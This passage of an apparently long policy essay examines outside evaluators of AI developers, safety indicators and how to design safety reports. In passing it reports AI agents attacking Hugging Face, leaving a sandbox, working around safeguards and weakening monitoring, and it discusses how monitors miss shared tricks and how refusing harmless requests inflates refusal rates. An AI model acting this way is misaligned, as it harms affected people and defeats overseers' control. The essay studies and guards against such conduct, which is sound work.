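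Amodei made the promise outside the registration statement, so investors who sued over it would probably have to prove fraud, including that he knew the promise was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. A later decision to release a risky model wouldn't prove fraud by itself. Investors would have a much stronger case with internal records showing that, when he spoke, Anthropic had already decided to release a model that its own staff did not believe was safe.

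## Can outside evaluators close the gap?

An evaluator whom a developer lets in can read its internal records while a model is still in training, whereas investors who sue over a safety promise may need years to obtain them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They could check much that outsiders have to take on trust, but the developer still chooses them and sets their terms.

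### What independence consists of

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in some respects and dependent on it in others.

| Question | How the answer can weaken the evaluator's report |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer can pick one that is known to be lenient |
| Who pays? | An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to please the client |
| What can the evaluator see? | The developer can hold back the records that would show the problem |
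| Who sets the method? | The developer can ask for a test that it expects to pass |
| Who controls publication? | The developer can remove a finding or the evidence for it |
| What happens to staff who talk? | Employees who fear for their jobs won't mention what the records leave out |

Money is the most familiar of these concerns. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Even so, an assessor that hopes for more work may soften a result. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That standard fits poorly with one of Anthropic's own choices, the consultancy Accenture, which also has a business partnership with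 Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude.

Evaluators who refuse payment from AI developers still need access to their systems. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A nonprofit whose reputation depends on access to the leading developers has a lot to lose if one of them withdraws that access.

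### Auditors who no longer worked for the polluter

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether changing auditors' incentives changes what they report. Many industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers followed 473 plants for two years and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a different system.

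The new system assigned auditors to plants at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent technicians repeated the auditors' readings at a sample of plants. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher, as some English ambulance services did with slow response times. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust from chimneys, but repeat measurements put the share at 59 percent.

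The new system's incentives made auditors 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The incentives also led plants to cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction among the worst polluters. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives, since the same firms could do honest work. Suppose a false report brings an auditor future business worth F, and a check exposes it with probability q at a cost of C to the auditor. Lying pays if:

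F > qC

When plants choose their auditors and nobody repeats the measurements, F is large and q is close to zero. Random assignment removes most of F, because a plant can't rehire an auditor as a reward for a favourable report, and repeat measurements raise q. The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

The plants probably cleaned up because the regulator could punish them and could tell from honest reports which ones to punish. An honest report on an AI model would have less effect if nobody with power over the developer acted on it. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers kept promoting their findings inside Indian government agencies. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

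AI developers could copy some parts of this system more easily than others. Two teams can test the same saved copy of a model, which makes repeat measurement simpler than at a chimney whose emissions vary from day to day. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few organisations are qualified to do the work. There is also no agreed limit for a model's recklessness and no standard instrument for measuring it, so two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions.

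### Audit as a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power was less hopeful about auditing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors usually can't inspect an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its systems for controlling the work. Organisations then put effort into keeping records that an auditor can check. The audit reassures people whether or not the work improves, and when an audit fails, they tend to blame the individual auditor and ask for more auditing. The independent adviser who endorsed the Nimrod safety case without checking it properly is an example. An AI evaluator could give similar reassurance by certifying only that a developer ran the tests in its safety framework.

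Power's argument rests mainly on interpreting how auditing spread through British institutions, and he didn't measure its effects. His argument is compatible with the Gujarat result, because the auditors there had to measure chimney emissions and other people repeated the measurements. An evaluator who tests the model is similar to those auditors, while one who reviews the developer's paperwork is closer to the ritual Power describes.

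A review of a developer's methods can still lead the developer to change them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them by retraining them. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its method instead. It changed the procedure in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This showed readers that the review had affected the work, but not whether the assessors had missed something.

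### Promises about publication

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI later said assessors should have "editorial independence".

Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published an open letter with its conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the forum asked for the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces that a developer's own assessors have. It also asked for access to the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialities at each developer. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter,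 including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

The companies offered less in private negotiations than they had promised. Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened.

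Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish if it has worked with them before, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

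OpenAI had used approval rights before. In November 2025 it published extracts from its contracts with assessors, one of which required OpenAI's written approval before any publication. Another let researchers publish results from publicly available models without this approval. Under such terms, OpenAI has the most control over findings about a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

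OpenAI had also recently used a stricter arrangement than the one it described to Reuters. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

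The right to disclose redactions changes what readers can infer from evaluators' reports. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, 20 of which contain a serious finding, and developers redact the finding in half of those. If evaluators can't mention the redactions, readers see 90 reassuring reports and don't know that one in nine had a serious finding removed. If evaluators can say that a redaction affected their conclusions, readers can identify those ten reports.

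### The report on the Hugging Face attack

METR and Redwood had also investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. The volume of material forced them to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

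OpenAI redacted non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access they eventually received.

They also acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Even without a threat, an evaluator may reasonably think that a gentler report this year will make several more reports possible, and readers can't tell how much gentler it was. A legal right of access would remove much of this pressure, because the evaluator could return whether or not the developer liked the last report.

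### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations,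 and he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers' open letter had mentioned, and denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the full statement, in which OpenAI also agreed with the letter that advanced models must be kept monitorable and said it was still committed to embedded assessors.

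Outsiders can't determine who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. The employee might have passed on something the company had good reason to protect. But if the rules on talking to evaluators were clear, it is odd that someone whose job was to talk to evaluators says he still doesn't know which conversation broke the rules.

The dismissals could make evaluators less effective even if OpenAI was justified. Other employees know that colleagues who worked closely with METR lost their jobs, but not what those colleagues did wrong, so they may decide to say as little as possible to evaluators. The evaluators' letter asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation, which doesn't help an employee who speaks to one.

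### What the developers have agreed to since

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It has also engaged Accenture and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The comparison below covers three of these agreements. The OpenAI terms come mainly from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes Anthropic's power to redact.

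| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected safety tests |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Apollo publishes two reports, but OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask for redactions and results on internal-only models stay private |

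OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce said its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

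Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest others. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI also agreed not to ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring review.

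The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limitation. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and under Transluce's terms the public would not learn what an assessor had found in such a model. However, the full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

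The four assessors also do different kinds of work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers debug and improve models. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. The work may make the models safer, but it doesn't count as an independent check on OpenAI's claims.

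### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits. He and more than 30 researchers proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which rise from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches practice at the time of the proposal, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

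OpenAI's new pilots go beyond Level 1 access by including training records and unreleased models, but they are short and cover only what OpenAI agreed to show. METR's work at Anthropic probably goes further, but neither is close to Level 4. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack depended on OpenAI for their transcripts and found gaps because they happened to look for them. A developer that wanted to deceive an evaluator could leave fewer signs.

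AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, partly from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit if insurers started to require audits. These funding ties don't invalidate the levels, but readers can reasonably ask about them, since AVERI wants auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest.

### What governments ask for

In late September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to working with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, one page long, and includes no instructions for how the reviews should be conducted. OpenAI cited its four pilots as supporting its commitments under the accord, but a company could probably cite a much weaker review in the same way.

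The EU's code of practice is more demanding. It requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. The developer still chooses the evaluator. In California, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Another bill, AB 1405, proposed in 2025 that the state create a register where AI auditors would enrol and the public could report their misconduct. This could help exclude bad auditors, but developers still wouldn't be required to hire a good one.

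Governments can also obtain records that developers don't want to share. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI can refuse to give an evaluator a document, but it would need a legal reason to refuse a court. But lawsuits are slow and usually begin after something has gone wrong.

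### Keeping secrets without hiding findings

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict what evaluators publish, beyond keeping dangerous details from attackers. Training methods and computing budgets are valuable to competitors, and an evaluator may work at one developer this year and its rival the next. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

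The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a developer rewards its models in training is commercially sensitive, but it may also cause a model to misbehave. If the developer alone decides which facts are secret, it can hide an embarrassing finding without breaking any promise about editorial independence.

An opinion article in Financial Express proposes that the evaluator control its own conclusions, while the developer could correct errors, add evidence and identify dangerous details. An independent reviewer with security expertise would decide which of those details to withhold. The published report would still include the conclusion and the reasons for any redactions, and it would note any serious disagreement.

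The procedure would need a deadline, since a developer could otherwise delay publication of a finding until the model was obsolete. OpenAI's principles for assessors already include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A developer might get 30 days to repair a weakness. The evaluator could then publish that it had found a way for agents to avoid monitoring, how serious the weakness was, and whether the repair worked when tested, but the method would stay secret. A developer that wanted more time would have to persuade the reviewer.

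Reviewers would also have to decide how to handle trade secrets, which the article barely covers. They could let evaluators state that a training method made a model more deceptive without describing the method. If even that would reveal too much, the full finding could go to a regulator with the power to act on it. A regulator or a fund shared by several developers should choose and pay the reviewer, because a developer that did so itself would recreate the problem Gujarat had with its auditors.

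## Which indicators follow safety performance?

An evaluator with full access and full freedom to publish still has to decide what to measure. A lagging indicator is a count or rate of harm or failure that has already occurred, such as deaths per year. A leading indicator is a measure of whether protections work, taken before harm occurs, such as the share of alarms that pass inspection. Lagging indicators are closer to what readers care about, but serious harm is often too rare for them to reveal much. Leading indicators provide plenty of data, but someone has to show that they are related to harm.

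### Counting small leaks

The chemical and petroleum industries have used major unplanned releases as a main safety measure since the mid-1990s, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. But BP's executives were still relying on injury rates when the Texas City refinery exploded in 2005. In April 2010 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas industry's trade association, issued RP 754, a standard that sorts warning signs and accidents into four tiers.

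Explosions at any one refinery are too rare to be a useful measure, so Tiers 1 and 2 also cover smaller releases of material from pipes and tanks. The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) sets the thresholds. A release belongs in Tier 1 if, for example, it kills a worker, injures one badly enough to miss a day's work, or causes a fire that does at least $100,000 of damage. Tier 2 includes releases that cause a recordable injury or a fire that does at least $2,500 of damage. Injuries that don't involve a release, such as a fall on the stairs, don't count. The threshold for flammable gas that leaks outdoors is 500 kilograms in an hour for Tier 1 and 50 for Tier 2, even if the gas never ignites.

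Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, such as pressure above the safe limit. Tier 4 measures how well staff run those systems, for instance whether they complete safety actions. *Recommended Practice 754* treats Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for public reporting and reserves Tiers 3 and 4 for each facility's internal use.

For the first two tiers, companies calculate a rate per 200,000 hours worked, as Transocean did for injuries. API chose this denominator as a compromise between relevance to harm, available data and ease of use across different plants. The denominator excludes hours spent on major construction projects, because counting the hours of thousands of builders would lower the rate without making the plant safer.

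The tiers are useful only if small failures share causes with large ones. Safety managers have long assumed this about injuries, using a "safety pyramid" with a fixed number of minor accidents for each death. Rebbitt, a safety professional, doubts the original ratios but thinks the idea may still have merit. RP 754 has a firmer basis than the injury pyramid, because one corroded pipe can cause both a small leak and a large one. However, this does not justify multiplying the number of small leaks by a fixed ratio to predict explosions.

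### The same tiers for AI

AI developers could sort their own failures in a similar way. The tiers proposed here keep API's order but replace the escape of material with a model taking an unauthorised action or giving dangerous help.

| Tier | AI counterpart | Examples that developers have published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm, such as a death, a serious injury, or a break-in or financial loss above a fixed threshold | Accounts of individual cases, such as the attack on Hugging Face |
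| 2 | An unauthorised action or dangerous answer that takes effect but does less damage | OpenAI's account of a model that left its sandbox and posted its work publicly |
| 3 | A safeguard fails a test, or a model tries to get around one in use | Test results in system cards; Anthropic's figure for how often monitors caught Mythos 5.1 working around safeguards |
| 4 | Share of known weaknesses that staff repair and retest by a deadline | OpenAI's list of which reviewers' recommendations it adopted before releasing gpt-oss |

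Developers have therefore published something from every tier, but much of it is individual cases or test results. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the source of the Tier 2 example, describes several failures but doesn't give the number of runs in which they could have occurred. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.1, fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs that monitors examined, is closer to a Tier 3 rate.

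Rates also depend heavily on the unit. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that coding agents severely weakened monitoring or review, without the user's permission, in 1.9 percent of sessions in a public dataset. This rate is about 190 times Anthropic's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many outputs and the sources count different behaviour. Readers can't rank developers by such rates without a common definition and unit.

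### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a tester runs a model n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

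p ≈ 3/n

A tester with 300 clean runs can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 percent, but not lower ones. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and even that rate would mean 1,000 failures a month for a product with 10 million monthly runs. If the tester sees one failure in n runs, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

The rule understates the possible failure rate when runs resemble one another. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 10 tasks repeated 30 times each, and the model either always fails a task or never does. The tester then has only 10 independent results, and 10 clean results are compatible with failure on 26 percent of tasks. Communication between agents creates a similar problem. When OpenAI's models shared a message board during their hacking test, one agent's discovery could change what hundreds of others did.

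A difference between test conditions and real use can be a bigger problem, because more test runs don't fix it. Suppose 1 percent of real use involves a situation the tests never include, and the model fails in 5 percent of those cases. Its overall failure rate is then at least 5 in 10,000, even if 30,000 test runs without a failure seemed to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those in actual use. People who want dangerous help also look for weak points, so their requests don't resemble a random sample of the test set.

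### How much of an injury rate is luck?

The same statistics apply to accidents at work. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2021) studied the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the injury rate that Transocean used in its bonuses. Ten construction organisations gave them monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked over 15 years. For each organisation, the researchers fitted a statistical model to past injury rates and tested how well it predicted later ones.

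The best model predicted the observed injury rate in only 2 to 4 percent of trials, and Hallowell and colleagues concluded that 96 to 98 percent of the variation was random. That conclusion is too strong, because a model could miss the exact rate almost every time and still distinguish a dangerous company from a safe one. They also found that predicting future rates reasonably well required at least 100 months of data. They found no association between injury rates and deaths, but deaths are rare enough that the study could have missed a weak one.

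The paper reports a total of 3.26 trillion hours of work, which is almost certainly a mistake, because each organisation would have needed about 11 million full-time workers. The data came from the organisations' internal records, so readers can't easily check whether the error affected anything else.

The argument about chance doesn't depend on that total. In one of the paper's examples, a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. Chance could easily explain the difference, because the 95 percent intervals overlap, running from 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. Transocean's improvement from 0.77 to 0.74 is even less convincing. Over the hours its employees worked in 2010, it amounts to about 6 fewer incidents out of roughly 150, and chance alone typically moves such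 a count by about 12.

The findings also cast doubt on some leading indicators. Researchers usually validate a leading indicator by checking whether it predicts a lagging one, as Hallowell and his co-authors had done with the injury rate. If the injury rate is mostly noise, a leading indicator that predicts it poorly may still be good, and one that seemed to predict it in a small study may have done so by chance.

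AI developers have an advantage here because their products are used so much. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a month and a harm rate of 2 per million produces about 200 incidents a month, and that number would typically vary by only 14, or 7 percent, due to chance. A developer could therefore measure common harms precisely before it replaces the model, but it would still have almost no data on harms that occur once in several years.

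### When more reports mean fewer incidents

A developer can report only the incidents it detects:

reported incidents = true incidents × share detected

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in a year and detects 20 percent of them, so it reports 20. The next year it improves both its model and its monitoring. Actual incidents fall to 60, and it detects 50 percent of them, so it reports 30. Reported incidents have risen by 50 percent even though actual incidents have fallen by 40 percent. A donor, investor or regulator who punishes the increase gives the developer a reason to monitor less.

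How much a monitor detects can vary greatly. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once it no longer had access to the model's written reasoning. A count of flagged actions is of little use unless the developer also estimates how many the monitor missed.

One way to estimate a monitor's detection rate is to plant known cases of misbehaviour and count how many it catches. OpenAI did something similar when it replayed situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. It said its new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, but gave no detection rate. Planted cases cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

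Another way is to search twice. Suppose the monitor flags 30 incidents, and reviewers who haven't seen its results search the same records and find 20, of which 10 were among the 30. The monitor caught half of what the reviewers found, so its 30 are probably about half of the total:

estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

This works if each search is no more likely to miss an incident that the other missed. If both miss the same subtle incidents, as two monitors built on similar models easily could, the true total is higher than 60.

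### Testing an indicator before relying on it

Before accepting an indicator, readers can check whether it gives warning before harm occurs and whether it changes when safety improves. It also helps to work out the easiest way to improve the figure without making anything safer, since somebody under pressure will probably find it. An outsider should also be able to recompute the figure.

| Indicator | Does it precede harm? | Does it respond to real improvement? | Cheapest way to improve the figure alone | Can an outsider recompute it? |
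|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of adversarial testing | Yes | No, because repairs don't change it | Repeat easy tests | Only from the developer's time records |
| Refusal rate on dangerous requests | Yes | Partly, because it leaves out what agents do | Refuse harmless requests too | Yes, with the questions and access to the model |
| Unauthorised actions per million agent runs | Often, because many do no damage | Yes, if detection and the mix of tasks stay the same | Monitor less, narrow the definition, or add trivial runs | Only with access to run records |
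| Time from detection to containment | Only harm that a faster response could prevent | Yes, for the response | Start the clock late | Only with access to alerts and logs |

Hours of testing measure only effort, so the share of repairs that hold up on retesting is a better indicator.

Outsiders can easily check the refusal rate for dangerous requests, but a developer can reach 100 percent with a model that refuses everything. Developers should therefore also report the refusal rate for harmless requests. A model that refuses 95 percent of dangerous requests and 2 percent of harmless ones is probably better at recognising danger than one that refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and 40 percent of harmless ones. In Baker's terms, adding the second rate narrows the angle between the measure and what readers value.

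Unauthorised actions per million runs is the best of the four indicators for agents, because it measures what they do in use and there are enough events to count. However, a developer can lower the rate by adding short runs. If it has 10 unauthorised actions in a million long runs, and adds 9 million runs that each take a few seconds and have no unauthorised actions, the rate drops from 10 per million to 1. API avoided a similar problem by leaving out construction hours. An AI developer could publish separate rates for short and long runs, and for agents with and without access to outside systems.

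The time to containment depends on when staff start the clock, as the ambulance services' response times did. OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity 23 days before the company connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face, so the choice of starting date could change the reported time by that much. Starting from the first alert would be harder to manipulate. Developers should also include cases that are still open, or the average would leave out the slowest ones.

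None of these indicators has a long record of predicting serious harm from AI. Researchers could start with the common events and check whether products with more Tier 3 failures in one quarter have more Tier 2 events in the next. They would need far more data to establish the link from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

### Catastrophes without precedent

No indicator measures the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, because there are no past cases to count and nobody knows how many situations so far could have led to one. The 3/n rule doesn't help, because even a billion ordinary conversations don't test whether a model could take over a laboratory's computers.

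A developer instead has to argue the point by setting out how the catastrophe could happen and what would prevent it in each case. To claim that a model couldn't secretly copy itself to outside computers, for example, it would have to show that the model lacks the skill or that safeguards would stop it. If monitors catch all 300 attempts that testers stage, the developer can say the monitors would probably miss fewer than 1 percent of similar attempts. The developer still has to judge whether a real attempt would resemble the staged ones, and critics need to see its reasons.

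The argument also has to cover failures that several safeguards share. If three safeguards each miss 1 attempt in 100 and fail independently, all three miss 1 in a million. But if 1 attempt in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats them all, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. Testing each safeguard separately could produce excellent results without revealing the trick, so the developer has to explain why the safeguards wouldn't fail together and invite people with full access to prove that explanation wrong.

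## How should a safety report be designed?

A developer can choose a good indicator and still report it in a way that tells readers little. Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, and its entire safety report is "4,200 hours of testing, 37 tests passed". Readers can't tell how many tests the agent failed, whether the tests resembled customers' work, or how often the agent does something nobody authorised.

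### The same report, rewritten

The developer could instead have written this:

> Before launch, we predicted that our agent would take an unauthorised action in fewer than 5 of every 10,000 runs, after allowing for cases our reviewers miss. Customers ran it 2 million times between April and June. We reviewed 40,000 of those runs, drawn at random, and found 6 unauthorised actions, or 1.5 per 10,000 (95 percent interval 0.55 to 3.3). That implies about 300 unauthorised actions across all runs (110 to 650). An outside evaluator had also planted 50 known cases, and our reviewers caught 30 of them. Allowing for the 40 percent they missed, we estimate 500 unauthorised actions, or 2.5 per 10,000, but the rate could be as high as 5.4. We have not yet shown that our prediction was right, so we will review another 40,000 runs by September. We started 52 tests before launch. The agent passed 37 and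 failed 9, and we abandoned 6. The appendix describes them all.

The interval comes from asking which true rates could plausibly produce six cases in a sample of this size. If the expected number were below 2.20, six or more would turn up less than 2.5 percent of the time. If it were above 13.06, six or fewer would be equally unlikely. The upper limits follow from the second number:

found by reviewers: 13.06 ÷ 40,000 = 3.3 per 10,000

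after allowing for missed cases: 13.06 ÷ 40,000 ÷ 0.6 = 5.4 per 10,000

The 60 percent is itself an estimate, from 30 catches in 50 planted cases. The true share could easily be as low as 46 percent or as high as 72 percent, which would put the central estimate between about 415 and 650.

A customer who runs the agent 10,000 times a month can expect two or three unauthorised actions and decide whether that is acceptable. A sceptic who thinks the reviewers catch only 40 percent can recalculate the total as 750. A regulator can compare the result with the prediction and see what further evidence would settle the matter. If the next 40,000 runs also contain six cases, the upper limit falls to 4.4, which supports the developer.

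Readers can also tell when an apparent improvement may be due to chance. If the developer finds three cases in a new sample of 40,000 after an update, the measured rate has halved, but chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about a quarter of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real halving, the developer would need to review roughly 300,000 runs before the update and as many after it.

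A small random sample will probably miss a single disaster. If one of the 2 million runs did enormous damage, a 2 percent sample would have only a 2 percent chance of including it. The developer therefore also has to search all its records for serious cases and report those separately.

### Seven rules and the failures behind them

Each part of the rewritten report guards against a failure that has already misled readers, in AI or elsewhere.

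| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| State the claim and what would refute it | Anthropic rated the risk from very different models "very low" |
| Fix measures and thresholds before the results are known | Transocean claimed a record year after changing its formula |
| Publish exposure and the sampling method | Transocean's average over about 130 rigs concealed the Deepwater Horizon's rate |
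| Report failed and abandoned tests | A laboratory with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test |
| List every changed commitment and its direction | Developers' own accounts left most changes to their safety frameworks unclear |
| Let a third party recompute a random sample | Auditors in Gujarat passed plants that broke the pollution limit |
| Give the board, the regulator and the public the same figures, with redactions marked | OpenAI received a 61-page review of its monitoring, and the public got a summary |

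Stelling and colleagues recommend that a developer state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then pair each warning threshold with a required level of protection. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must have the matching protection in place or pause. They point out that an explicit limit also makes any later weakening of it visible.

In the rewritten report, the prediction succeeds with an upper limit of 3.3, but allowing for missed cases raises the limit to 5.4 and leaves the question open. A developer that hadn't decided beforehand whether to include this allowance could have reported the more favourable result without saying anything false.

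Some evidence from medicine suggests that fixing measures in advance changes what people report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-treatment trials funded by a US government institute. Researchers began to register their main measure publicly in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

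The case for reporting failed tests is stronger. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with what journals had published. The regulator considered about half of the trials positive, but a doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent were. An AI developer can produce the same effect by rerunning a test with small changes and reporting only the passes. A model with a 50 percent chance of passing each version has a 97 percent chance of passing at least one of five, if the results are independent.

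### Listing every change

Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty" that would require developers to list each material change to a commitment, say whether the change made the commitment stronger or weaker, and let readers check the entry against the text. For Google DeepMind's revised threshold on AI research, an entry could read: "We removed the 2020–2024 baseline and now require that a model has already accelerated progress. Weaker."

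Such a list goes further than the justification that California requires. It is also easier to use than a redline, which doesn't separate important edits from trivial ones. In the revision that Zhu traced, the redline also didn't show the direction of two of the five material changes. A developer could technically comply with the duty by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the one that breaks a promise. Readers therefore need the list to find the important changes and the redline to check the list.

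The duty should also cover commitments that a developer moves to another document. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it moved its promises about security audits to a separate compliance document, and its account of the revision didn't connect the two. The compliance document has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the hosting portal, so outsiders can't verify it. Developers should keep old versions online, and researchers who score frameworks should state which version they scored.

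### What a third party should recompute

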